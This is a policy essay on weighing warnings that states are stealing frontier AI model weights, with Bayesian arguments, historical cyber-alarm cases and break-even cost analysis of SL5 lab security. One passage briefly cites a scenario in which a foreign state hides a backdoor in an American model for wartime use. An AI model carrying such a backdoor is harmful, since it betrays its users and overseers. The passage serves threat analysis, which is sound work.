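Mobilisers have a better argument for overstatement. If legislators automatically halve every warning they hear, a speaker who believes the chance is 20% could say 40% and leave them believing 20%. This works only until legislators notice. Once they realise that speakers double their estimates, they will discount more heavily, and a speaker who honestly reports 40% will leave them with too low a number. Anyone who wants to warn again next year also has to consider how false alarms affect trust, which researchers have studied.

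Overstatement can also mobilise people to do the wrong thing. Somebody who believes that China already has everything may see little point in paying for security, an inference the Harrises felt they had to argue against. Others may want to expel Chinese researchers, or may support the offensive operations that the Harrises recommend, though they admit these carry some risk of escalation. How strong the response should be depends on how likely and how advanced the attacks are, so even a campaign for action needs accurate claims.

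Aschenbrenner could make much of the case for action without the exaggerated claim that the theft has begun. He could still say that a determined China could probably take the weights, that labs won't fix this alone, and that the defences take years to build.

### Evidence that stays secret

Officials may have better evidence than they can publish. If an agency reveals that it has detected a break-in, the attacker learns which method failed and may work out how the agency noticed. Ladish pointed out that most of the targets listed in leaked NSA records had never been publicly identified as victims. It would therefore be unfair to treat a warning as baseless just because the speaker can't share the evidence.

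The public still has to decide how much to believe without being able to examine the evidence. The Harrises blacked out parts of their report and randomised the length of the gaps. Redaction is sensible where the text would explain how to wreck a data centre, but it also keeps readers from judging some of the claims. The *Financial Times* got even the widely reported security ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic from two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

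Reassurances can also rest on secret evidence. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said the cryptographic weaknesses found by their unreleased models posed no immediate threat to the public (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Outsiders who can't see the research have to rely on the companies' account of its dangers.

A listener can treat an unproved warning as evidence, and how strong it is depends on when the speaker would give it. In terms of odds:

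odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning, if there is an attack) ÷ P(warning, if there isn't)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a state is attacking the labs. If officials would warn 90% of the time when they knew of an attack and 30% of the time otherwise, a warning triples the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If they would warn 90% of the time in either case, the listener should stay at 20%. Officials who warn in order to mobilise people, whatever the secret files contain, therefore make it harder for listeners to believe an official who has seen an attack.

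### What officials could disclose

Officials can support a warning with specifics without publishing everything they know. In an April 2026 memorandum quoted by CNAS (2026), an American think tank, the White House accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it doesn't require access to the weights. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI gave more detail in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, dated the activity back to at least late 2024, and described the proxy services that hid where the requests came from. They judged that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

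Officials could use the advisory's format to warn about weight theft, though the advisory itself isn't evidence that anyone has stolen weights. They could state whether they know of attempted or successful thefts, over what period, against roughly how many labs, and how confident they are that a state was responsible. They could withhold the victims' names and their detection methods. The named companies can dispute the September accusations, and American labs can check them against their own records, but neither is possible with a claim like "almost certainly penetrated".

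Labs can disclose their own weaknesses without waiting for an agency. According to Mehta, Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that its security couldn't stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. That is a useful warning about vulnerability, but it doesn't imply that such hackers have tried to break in.

Labs need more detail than the public does. Hendrycks and colleagues note that security agencies seldom tell private companies what they know about adversaries' hacking methods. The Harrises want a way to declassify such information quickly for labs, and Covino and Delaney, writing in The Cipher Brief, propose using both classified and unclassified channels. If a lab learns privately how a state breaks in, it can fix the weakness without alarming the public.

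Private briefings don't help voters decide whether to believe a warning, though. The congressional intelligence committees could read the secret evidence and tell the public whether it supports a particular claim, such as that a state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The public would still have to trust someone, but the committees would have read the evidence and wouldn't be the ones asking for funding. This would work best if they also announced when a claim went beyond the evidence, though that would be awkward for politicians who had already repeated the claim.

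## The case that public warnings need evidence of their own

People who hold this view can accept everything SL5's supporters say about design. They object only to treating that design as evidence that an attack is coming.

In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, given to newspaper editors in San Francisco in September, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara (1967) separated planning for the worst case from judging how likely it was. "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case," he said, so American nuclear forces had to be able to destroy the Soviet Union even after absorbing a surprise attack. He then asked whether the Soviet Union was seriously trying to gain the ability to wipe out those forces with a first strike. He believed it wasn't, though he couldn't be certain. He added that the question was in a sense irrelevant, because the United States would maintain its forces whatever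 the Soviets intended.

If a lab would adopt SL5 whether or not a state was trying to steal from it, nobody can infer from the adoption that a state is trying. A listener who thought there was a 10% chance of such an attempt should still think so after learning that the lab has adopted SL5. Suppose instead that the lab's managers have seen private intelligence, and would adopt SL5 60% of the time if a state were trying and 50% of the time if not. The listener should then move to about 12%. SL5's supporters want labs to prepare without waiting for signs of an attack, and the more closely labs follow this advice, the less people can learn about attacks from their preparations.

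### Loving the Cyber Bomb?

In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2011) compared the warnings about cyberattack then common in Washington with the case for invading Iraq. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and they distrusted the internet regulation that the warnings were meant to justify. They agreed that criminals and states attack networks, but objected that the public couldn't check the claims of looming catastrophe.

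Brito and Watkins started with a 2008 report by a commission of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The commission wrote that America was losing a battle "fought mainly in the shadows" and recommended regulating cyberspace. As evidence, it cited some cases of espionage and the hundreds of thousands of times a day that outsiders probed Defense Department computers. Even the least skilled hacker can probe a computer, which Brito and Watkins compared to trying a doorknob. The espionage was real but had no bearing on the chance that somebody could bring down the electricity grid.

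Their other main target was *Cyber War*, a 2010 bestseller by Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake. It describes refinery fires, clouds of chlorine, colliding airliners and several thousand deaths, and says any one of several states could do such damage in fifteen minutes. The table shows how some of its claims fared.

| Claim | Evidence offered | What Brito and Watkins found |
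|---|---|---|
| A computer worm helped cause the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern US | The worm was spreading at about that time | A US-Canadian task force had ruled out malicious software |
| Criminal hackers caused a 2007 blackout in Brazil | A CIA official's remark about unnamed countries | The utility, the grid operator and the regulator all blamed dirty insulators |
| States can wreck American infrastructure | Attacks that flooded Estonian, Georgian, American and South Korean websites with traffic | Such attacks block websites, but don't show an ability to derail trains or cut power |
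| Foreign hackers have planted "logic bombs" in the US grid | Unnamed sources | Nothing that the public could check |

Newspapers and politicians then repeated the claims. In April 2009 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed intelligence officials, that Chinese and Russian hackers had penetrated the grid. A *New York Times* reviewer mentioned that report in support of Clarke's book, and Senator Susan Collins cited it when introducing a cybersecurity bill. A reader who saw the claim in all these places might have counted several sources, though all of them may have relied on the same group of officials.

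Brito and Watkins gave Stuxnet as an example of the evidence they wanted. The worm, which researchers discovered in 2010, had damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Anyone with the skill could analyse its code, and outside evidence largely confirmed the damage. They still called it a single data point. It proved that such weapons were possible, but not that anybody was likely to use one against a power grid.

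They also looked at who gained from alarm. Analysts expected the US government to spend $10.5 billion a year on information security by 2015, and Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other arms companies had opened cybersecurity divisions. Mike McConnell, a former NSA director who kept warning that America would lose a cyberwar, had become a vice president of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. When the Air Force sought a site for its new Cyber Command, communities in 18 states competed for the jobs. Bossier, Louisiana, began building an $11 million bomb-resistant "cyber fortress" with a moat.

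Brito and Watkins asked officials to drop the doomsday rhetoric and declassify evidence about the threats. They wanted policymakers to treat espionage, website attacks and physical sabotage as separate problems, and to regulate only after showing that private companies were spending too little on security and that the benefits of regulation would exceed its costs.

Their complaint about conflation applies to AI labs. Citing the American agencies' advisory on distillation as evidence of weight theft would confuse two threats. Their complaint about interests applies too, since Gladstone and Irregular both work in AI security, and labs may also gain if the public sees their models as national treasures.

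### The reply from Princeton

*Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, rejected most of this. The author agreed that a probe is like a rattled doorknob, but replied that anyone whose doorknob rattles thousands of times a day lives in a bad neighbourhood. The author also thought it absurd to demand numbers before paying for protection, since nobody insists on a public count of foreign spies and the damage they do before funding the CIA. The post argued that we should rely on cybersecurity experts just as we rely on people who know about spying.

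The author conceded that the 2003 blackout wasn't an attack, but argued that a failure that can happen by accident can also be caused on purpose. He or she mentioned verified attacks on water systems but didn't name one, and agreed with Brito and Watkins that officials classify too much and, "reluctantly", that contractors had come for the money. But researchers had been discussing the problems long before the contractors arrived, and people can profit from a real problem.

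The point about profit is entirely right. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ask for evidence, but it can't show that a claim is false. The argument from accidents does show vulnerability, and hackers did cut the power to part of Ukraine in December 2015. But the fact that an attacker could bring down a grid doesn't mean that somebody is about to attack it. The bad neighbourhood argument is less convincing. Automated programs probe nearly every system on the internet, so a lab that counts a million probes a day learns very little from them about the intentions of a foreign intelligence service.

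The comparison with the CIA is the most useful part of the reply because it exposes a weakness in Brito and Watkins's demand for verifiable evidence of the threat, including its probability, before the government acted. That demand is too strict when a defence takes five years to build and the theft it guards against can't be undone. Governments fund counterintelligence, and the NRC makes power plants hire guards, without publishing the probability of an attack. But a government can fund the CIA without announcing that spies have almost certainly penetrated a particular ministry. If it did announce this, people would reasonably ask how it knew. The Princeton author's defence of spending under uncertainty therefore doesn't support a public claim that sounds certain.

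### Preparing for the wrong attack

Brandon Valeriano, a political scientist who collects data on cyber conflict between states, thinks fear of the worst case can also weaken ordinary security. If you prepare for the worst case, he said in BRINK News' *‘Cyber Pearl Harbor’ Isn’t Coming. The Real Threat May Be More Mundane*, "you can omit the more basic, mundane issues". Most of what states do to each other online is espionage and low-level disruption. Many companies still neglect basic protection and assume their IT department is also their security department.

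He added that people who already believe in a threat will treat any example as proof of it. Valeriano and Maness (2018) gave an example in *How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data*. A security company called Norse published an animated map of a "global cyber war", and in August 2017 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tweeted a picture of it as though it showed real attacks under way. According to Valeriano and Maness, the map mostly showed automated programs hitting decoy computers and was meant to attract interest in the company.

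Valeriano does not measure how much basic security organisations give up when they prepare for the worst. Paul Ohm made a similar argument in a 2008 law review article about fear of the all-powerful hacker. According to the Cato Institute's *The Cyberskeptics*, he argued that overrating such "superusers" leads people to waste resources on unrealistic threats and leaves them more exposed to cybercrime. In principle, a lab that aims for SL5 avoids this problem, because each of RAND's levels includes the ones below it. But a frightened board could still pay for the exotic defences before the basic ones.

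Valeriano's data are less reassuring for AI labs than his tone suggests. He and Maness found that states hold back from destructive cyberattacks, partly, he thinks, because they fear retaliation. He said there is no such restraint on spying, "one of the oldest professions in the world". Copying a model's weights is spying, so the record that makes a "cyber Pearl Harbor" look unlikely gives no reason to think that theft from a lab is unlikely.

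### Worst cases on both sides

McNamara's second argument in the speech is harder to reconcile with the first. He warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons. He said that a build-up by either side, whatever its intent, would trigger a reaction from the other, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" fuelled the arms race (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction*, 2014). If each government prepares for the worst it can plausibly expect from the other, its preparations give the other more reason to expect the worst too.

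Defensive weapons could have the same effect. McNamara explained that a heavy defense against Soviet missiles would lead the Soviets to build enough new missiles to offset it, according to the summary in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). He then announced a lighter defense against China. The political scientist Halperin, who later studied the decision, called the speech the most puzzling event in it, since McNamara had spent the first fourteen pages arguing that the arms race had made neither side safer.

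The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the theory a "portentous tautology". Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said the Soviets built up whether America built up or slowed down. If he was right, American restraint would have saved money but wouldn't have slowed the Soviets. In 2021, Payne's *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* was still comparing the theory with the historical record.

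The "missile gap" is a clearer case of a false public claim. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said the Soviets had pulled ahead in long-range missiles. Air Force units estimated that the Soviets had 500 to 1,000, while the CIA estimated 50. According to Brito and Watkins, the United States had 2,000 such missiles at the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and the Soviets had fewer than 100. McNamara said it took about three weeks in office to learn that the gap was in America's favour.

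But correcting the claim didn't end the build-up. In December 1962, knowing this, McNamara privately advised Kennedy to take the number of weapons any reasonable person would think necessary, "double it and buy it". Careful planners with accurate numbers can also drive an arms race, so public exaggeration is only part of the problem.

An AI lab that vets its staff and isolates its network threatens a rival much less than a missile does, but it may still make the rival feel less safe if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that states feel safer when they can see inside each other's projects. Public warnings that China has already taken everything and is racing to build superintelligence pose a more direct danger, because people may conclude that American labs should go faster and spend less time on safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has written about the rhetoric of an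 AI race since 2018, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence for such a race was weak and that talking as if it existed could help to bring it about. Lohn's testimony that China seems to be running a different race is another reason to doubt that it is racing to build superintelligence.

The same facts about lab security can support opposite policies. Calling AI development a "race" makes waiting sound like losing, but someone who believes that a lab would leak its next model to China could reasonably want the lab to wait until it can protect the model, because a lead isn't worth much if the model leaks.

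### What suspicion did to scientists

The best evidence that a campaign against a foreign threat can do harm comes from American universities. In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop Chinese economic espionage, but it mostly pursued academics of Chinese origin over "research integrity", for example because they hadn't disclosed ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. Police arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped every charge a year later.

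Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities:

- 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers;
- 65% worried about collaborating with China;
- 61% had thought about leaving the United States;
- 45% of those who had received federal grants now wished to avoid applying for them;
- 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

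Engineers and computer scientists were among the most likely to want to avoid federal grants, and junior researchers were among the most likely to think about leaving.

These figures probably overstate the effect. The respondents weren't a random sample, and Xie and colleagues warn that frightened people may have been more willing to answer. Respondents also felt unsafe for other reasons, choosing anti-Asian hate and violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%). Thinking about leaving also doesn't mean that someone will leave. The researchers used the addresses on more than 2.3 million papers to track moves back to China, and found that these had been rising steadily before 2018 and then rose faster in most fields, but that the number of people who moved was still very small.

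A study of scientists' output avoids the problem of who chooses to answer a survey. In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of investigations that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began in 2018. They compared two groups of life scientists in the United States: 35,140 who had written papers with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014, and 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were all in other countries. They measured how the gap between the groups changed after 2018. The scientists with ties to China published about 2% less than they otherwise would have, and citations to their work fell by about 10%. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic. Some of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become unwilling to start new projects with Chinese partners.

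By July 2021 the disclosed NIH cases involved 214 scientists, so most of the 35,140 can't have been under investigation. This suggests fear spread well beyond the people officials suspected.

Thorp (2022), editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* that there was "scant evidence" that the wrongdoing the campaign turned up justified the expense and heartache. Linwei Ding's conviction shows that some theft of AI secrets is real, but officials can prosecute theft without treating every collaboration with China as a warning sign.

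These harms came from investigations, arrests and lost funding, which are much more frightening than a speech or an essay, so the studies can't show what an exaggerated warning does by itself. They do show what can happen when a government acts on a broad suspicion, and the AI industry would be exposed to the same harms because so many of its researchers are Chinese. Such suspicion could even make security worse. Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced in 2019 that he would return to China and now heads an AI institute at Peking University. A researcher who leaves a frontier lab because of suspicion takes years of know-how along, and network monitoring can't detect that loss.

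### False alarms

Warnings can also do harm if so many prove false that people respond less to later ones. Researchers had long suspected this of tornado warnings but had little evidence until Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, which compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. With other factors held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, roughly the difference between an average area and one with a fairly high rate, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. Survey research has since found that an area's false-alarm rate predicts how people respond to warnings, but not what they think the rate is.

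Failures to warn also destroy trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* notes that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the feared eruption never came, whereas failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Whakaari in New Zealand drew lasting criticism. The paper recommends presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, because people lose trust fastest when they take warnings as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing. It also cites evidence that being open about uncertainty can keep forecasters credible when their forecasts are imperfect.

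This supports warning people about state attackers, provided that the warning includes the uncertainty. But a town knows by evening whether the tornado came, whereas nobody may ever know whether a state copied a model. A claim that spies have "almost certainly" penetrated the labs is therefore hard to expose as a false alarm. A speaker who is wrong may keep an audience for longer than a bad weather forecaster would. Speakers who are right can't earn trust through a good record, so listeners can judge the warning only by the quality of its evidence.

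### Attackers who hide well

An obvious objection is that the best attackers leave the least evidence, so a public that waits for proof will hear about clumsy thieves but never about the most dangerous ones. Clarke and Knake made this argument in 2010, when they suggested that Russia was probably saving its best cyber weapons for a real war. The objection is partly right. Valeriano and Maness accept that researchers can hardly observe break-ins still under way, undiscovered flaws, or failed attempts. They also point out that a victim may learn of a break-in only afterwards, as the US government's personnel office did.

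Suppose a listener starts with a 20% belief that a state has stolen a model this year, and no evidence of a theft appears. If 90% of such thefts would have come to light, the listener's belief should drop to about 2%. If only 10% would have, it should drop to about 18%. The lack of evidence is therefore much less reassuring when the attacker is skilled, but it never raises the figure above 20%. The attacker's skill can explain why evidence is missing, but can't replace it. Anyone who says a theft has "almost certainly" happened must be relying on something else, such as a secret source.

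Requiring evidence only for what people claim also does not help the attacker. A lab can build its defences without proof of an attack, and a legislator can vote for them because a theft would be disastrous and hard to prevent. The requirement helps a hidden attacker only if legislators ignore every threat that nobody describes as certain. Legislators may sometimes do this, and that possibility is the mobilisers' best argument.

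An agency's stated judgement, with a level of confidence, would be enough to support a claim that states are trying to steal a model. A claim that a state has succeeded needs some sign that it did, though the public doesn't need proof that would stand up in court for either claim.

Silent copying is still a problem for this standard. Valeriano argues that cyber operations are often quite visible because the attacker harms or harasses the target, and Stuxnet came to light despite great efforts to hide it. A thief who copies a file harms nothing and has no reason to come back. Labs could at least tell the public how likely they would be to notice such a theft. A lab can hire testers to smuggle out a dummy file the size of a real model, and publish how often its staff caught them. If staff caught one attempt in ten, the lab's clean record would offer little reassurance, and publishing that figure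 would give the public a serious warning without claiming that a theft had occurred. The figure would overstate the lab's chance of catching the strongest states, which are better at hiding than any testers a lab can hire.

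## When a defence against an unlikely attack is worth its cost

A lab considering SL5 can work out how likely an attack would have to be for the protection to be worth the money, even if it doesn't know how likely an attack is. The calculation also helps with the dispute between SL5's supporters and people who prefer a graded approach, because the two sides may agree about what states will do and still disagree about costs, damage or how well the defence works.

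### The break-even probability

Suppose a state makes at most one attempt a year to steal a lab's model, and p is the chance that it tries. An attempt succeeds with probability s0 if the lab lacks the defence and s1 if the lab has it. A theft costs L, and the defence costs C a year. The expected yearly cost is:

- without the defence: p × s0 × L
- with the defence: p × s1 × L + C

The defence is worth buying if it lowers this cost, which happens when:

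p × (s0 − s1) × L > C

The break-even probability, p*, is the value of p at which the two sides are equal:

p* = C / (L × (s0 − s1))

The numbers in the table are only illustrative. In the basic case, the defence costs $1 billion a year and cuts the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.9 to 0.4.

| Case | Yearly cost (C) | Loss from theft (L) | Fall in chance of success (s0 − s1) | Break-even probability |
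|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $1 billion | $50 billion | 0.5 | 4% a year |
| Less valuable model | $1 billion | $5 billion | 0.5 | 40% a year |
| More dangerous model | $1 billion | $500 billion | 0.5 | 0.4% a year |
| Attacker switches to another way in | $1 billion | $50 billion | 0.1 | 20% a year |

A lab in the basic case should build the defence if it thinks there is a 5% chance of an attempt each year, even though it expects no attempt in 19 years out of 20. If the annual chance is 4%, the probability of no attempt in ten years is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%.

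A lab's decision to build the defence is therefore no evidence that an attack is likely. An outsider who trusts the lab's judgement can infer only that the lab puts the chance of an attack above its break-even probability, which may be as low as 0.4%. A refusal to build doesn't show that the lab thinks an attack is unlikely, either. A lab whose model would cost $5 billion to lose should refuse even if it thinks there is a 30% chance of an attempt this year.

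### Estimating the cost, the loss and the effect

Real costs are hard to estimate. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for an extra $2 billion in cyber and physical defences for American AI data centres by 2030, but that money is meant to close existing gaps, not to reach SL5. Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 report, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. If a lab had to pay $30 billion over ten years, C would be $3 billion and the break-even probability in the basic case would rise to 12%. A single lab might pay much less, because Nevo wants the government to own these facilities.

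The cost also includes slower research. The essay *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that security strong enough to stop a state would greatly slow research, including AI safety research. If a lab's research is worth $10 billion a year and the new rules slow it by a tenth, C rises by $1 billion. That doubles the break-even probability in the basic case, from 4% to 8%.

The loss is even harder to estimate. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if present trends continue. This indicates roughly what a thief would save, but the victims could lose far more if the thief used the model as a weapon. They could also lose less, because training an equally capable model quickly gets cheaper, and a determined state can always build last year's model. L therefore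 falls as a model ages, and a defence that is worth its cost in the first year may no longer be worth it by the third.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes a case in which stolen weights would be worth much less. Suppose developers stopped increasing their spending on training and instead improved their models by using a hundred times as much computing power to answer questions. A thief would save only the cost of training a model at about GPT-4's level, a cost that was falling about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay to run it. Developers have kept spending more on training, so this doesn't describe today's frontier. But a state short of chips may still gain less from a stolen model than its training cost suggests.

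The lab and the public should also use different values of L. Nevo's example is a foreign state that hides a backdoor in an American model for use in a war. The backdoor would not affect the company's profits in peacetime. If the lab would bear $5 billion of a $50 billion loss, its break-even probability is 40%, while the public's is 4%. If both agree that the chance of an attempt is 10%, the defence is worth its cost to the public but not, on commercial grounds, to the lab.

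Estimates of s0 and s1 matter just as much. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage uses "security doomers" for people who think AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it. In the formula, the first claim means that s1 is almost as high as s0, and the second means that C is very large. Brundage thinks preventing theft is hard but sometimes worth it, and that model weights are a good thing to protect.

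The defence would barely lower the chance of success if the RAND experts who considered SL3 sufficient are right, because s0 is already low for a lab at SL3. The same is true if those who considered every defence futile are right, because s1 stays high. If the defence lowered the chance of success by only 0.02 in the basic case, the break-even probability would be 100%.

The benefit is also smaller if the attacker can switch routes, so the lab has to estimate s1 for the attacker's best remaining route. Deterrence increases the benefit. If the defence in the basic case also made a state half as likely to try, the break-even probability would fall from 4% to about 2.9%.

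Mueller, in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, points out that a terrorist can turn from a protected target to an unprotected one of similar value. Likewise, if two labs have equally good models and only one is well protected, a state can steal from the other, and the public gets little for the money spent on protection. Mueller concluded that protecting targets makes sense only in a limited number of cases, partly because terrorists have nearly unlimited targets to choose from. But very few companies train frontier models, so protecting them all is at least possible.

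The basic case treats SL5 as a single purchase, which can hide an expensive last step. Suppose reaching SL4 would cost a lab $300 million a year and cut an attacker's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5. Going from SL4 to SL5 would cost another $700 million a year and cut that chance from 0.5 to 0.4.

- From the present level to SL4: 0.3 / (50 × 0.4) = 1.5%
- From SL4 to SL5: 0.7 / (50 × 0.1) = 14%

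At a 5% chance of an attempt, the complete package passes the test, but the lab would do better to stop at SL4. Supporters of a graded approach can cite this as a reason not to go straight to SL5. Supporters of SL5 can reply that SL4 may leave open one route that a top-tier state attacker would use anyway, in which case most of the benefit comes from closing that route. Settling this would require estimating how much each step reduces the strongest attacker's chance of success, which nobody has yet measured at an AI lab.

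### How many attacks would justify the spending?

Analysts often calculate a break-even point when they can't estimate the benefits of a security measure. RAND did this for a proposed rule on the documents people must show at US land borders, because the available data and methods were inadequate for an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

The best-known use of the method is a critique of American counterterrorism. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, estimated that by 2009 the US was spending $75 billion more a year on domestic security than before the attacks of September 2001. They made assumptions they considered generous to the government: that earlier measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45% of the original risk. The number of otherwise successful attacks per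 year needed to justify the extra spending is then $75 billion / (loss per attack × 0.45).

| Loss from one attack | Example | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The failed Times Square bombing of 2010, if it had worked | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | The London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | The attacks of September 2001 | About 1 a year |
| $5 trillion | A nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal in New York | 1 in 30 years |

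Mueller and Stewart concluded that the extra spending had been excessive, because attacks were far rarer than would have justified it. They could check their results against decades of records and against insurance prices. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year. They calculated from this that insurers put the chance of an attack on the property below one in 30,000 a year. An AI lab can calculate its break-even probability in the same way, but it has no comparable record of thefts to show whether the real risk is higher or lower.

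Their probability is also the chance of a successful attack without the new measures, while the break-even probability for a lab is the chance of an attempt, so comparing the two requires converting one of them. In the basic case, 90% of attempts succeed, so a 4% chance of an attempt means a 3.6% chance of a successful theft.

The nuclear example comes closest to justifying the spending, but Mueller and Stewart argued that someone who fears a nuclear bomb should spend on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on protecting everything. Similarly, a lab that bases its case for SL5 on a $500 billion loss should spend on protecting the model that could cause such a loss, not its customer service chatbot.

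They also criticised how the Department of Homeland Security ranked targets. The department often scored a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack on an 80-point scale, scored the likelihood of an attack on a 20-point scale, and added the two. A target that nobody would attack could get 80 points out of 100. The break-even formula multiplies the loss by the likelihood, so a defence against an attack with no chance of happening is worth nothing, however terrible the attack would be.

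Mueller and Stewart acknowledged that their total doesn't show that every measure was wasteful. The total also depends heavily on the rarest and worst attacks, which are the hardest to estimate from past attacks. SL5's supporters worry about a theft that would be similarly rare and severe, so the low average damage from past terrorism is weak evidence against their view.

### Planning for the worst outcome

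Nobody knows p, but the minimax rule doesn't require it. Under this rule, you choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, however likely each outcome is. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A will either earn you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either earn you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B looks like the sensible choice.

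Gardiner took the conditions for using the rule from the political philosopher John Rawls. The rule applies when you have no reliable probabilities, you care little about the gains you give up, and the other option could end in something you can hardly accept. A frontier lab may well lack reliable probabilities and face an unacceptable loss. But it cares a great deal about research speed, so it doesn't clearly meet the condition about gains.

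The rule also gives different answers depending on which scenarios the lab considers. The table adds some invented scenarios to the basic case.

| Scenario | Loss without the defence | Loss with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries | 0 | $1 billion |
| A state tries, and the defence would stop it | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| A state tries, and would succeed either way | $50 billion | $51 billion |
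| A rival overtakes the lab because security slowed its research | 0 | $101 billion |

If the lab considers only the possibility that nobody tries and an attack that the defence would stop, its worst loss is $50 billion without the defence and $1 billion with it, so it should build the defence. If it also considers an attack that succeeds either way, its worst loss is $50 billion without the defence and $51 billion with it, so it shouldn't. This is an absurd reason to reject a defence that stops many attacks. Adding the rival makes building the defence look even worse, but adding a $500 billion theft that the defence would stop reverses the answer again.

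A variant called minimax regret compares each choice with the best one for that scenario. It gives a sensible result for the attack that succeeds either way, since building the defence then wastes only $1 billion. But if the lab includes the rival, the greatest regret is $101 billion for building and $49 billion for not building, so one speculative scenario still determines the choice. The security writer Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote, complained that worst-case thinking "can be used to support any position or its opposite".

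Gardiner answers by considering only realistic scenarios, much as the NRC refused to plan for every conceivable attack. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses a scenario as unrealistic has already judged its probability, at least roughly. A lab that uses minimax therefore still has to estimate how likely an attack is. It makes that estimate when it lists the scenarios, where other people are less likely to notice it.

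Sunstein thinks the rule can still make sense when the worst outcome is far worse than the others and avoiding it costs little. He also thinks that regulators seldom know nothing about the probabilities, and that break-even analysis can often help when they know a range. If a lab is confident that the chance of an attempt is between 5% and 30% a year, it should build a defence with a break-even probability of 4%, and it doesn't have to choose a number within the range. If the range is 1% to 10%, the calculation doesn't settle whether to build the defence, and the lab may want to postpone the decision while keeping the option to act later.

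### Paying now to be able to decide later

Under the SL5 Task Force's plan, a lab could activate SL5 within six months, which lets it postpone the decision to do so. Nevo similarly recommends that the US develop the tools for SL5 without necessarily deploying all of them, which would not by itself slow AI development. Nevo also suggests small pilot facilities that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, they could house a model that turns out after training to need the highest protection.

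An example with invented numbers illustrates when such an option is worth buying. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a state tries to steal a lab's best model. Losing today's model would cost $5 billion, so full SL5 would prevent an expected loss of only $50 million a year and isn't worth $1 billion. In five years the lab may have a model whose theft would cost $500 billion. Full SL5 would then prevent an expected loss of $5 billion a year, for a net benefit of $4 billion.

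If the lab waits until it has that model before starting work, it will need five years to build the defence. If it does the slow work now, it will need only six months. Preparing therefore brings 4.5 extra years of protection, worth about $18 billion (ignoring interest, and the fact that a thief needs to steal the model only once). If the preparation costs $2 billion, it is worth buying when the chance of having such a model exceeds:

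2 / 18 ≈ 11%

The lab can have good reason to prepare even though it thinks an attack is unlikely and full SL5 would waste money today. This is the strongest economic argument for the Task Force's plan. The graded camp can dispute how likely a company is to train such a model, because a company with a 1% chance shouldn't pay for the preparation.

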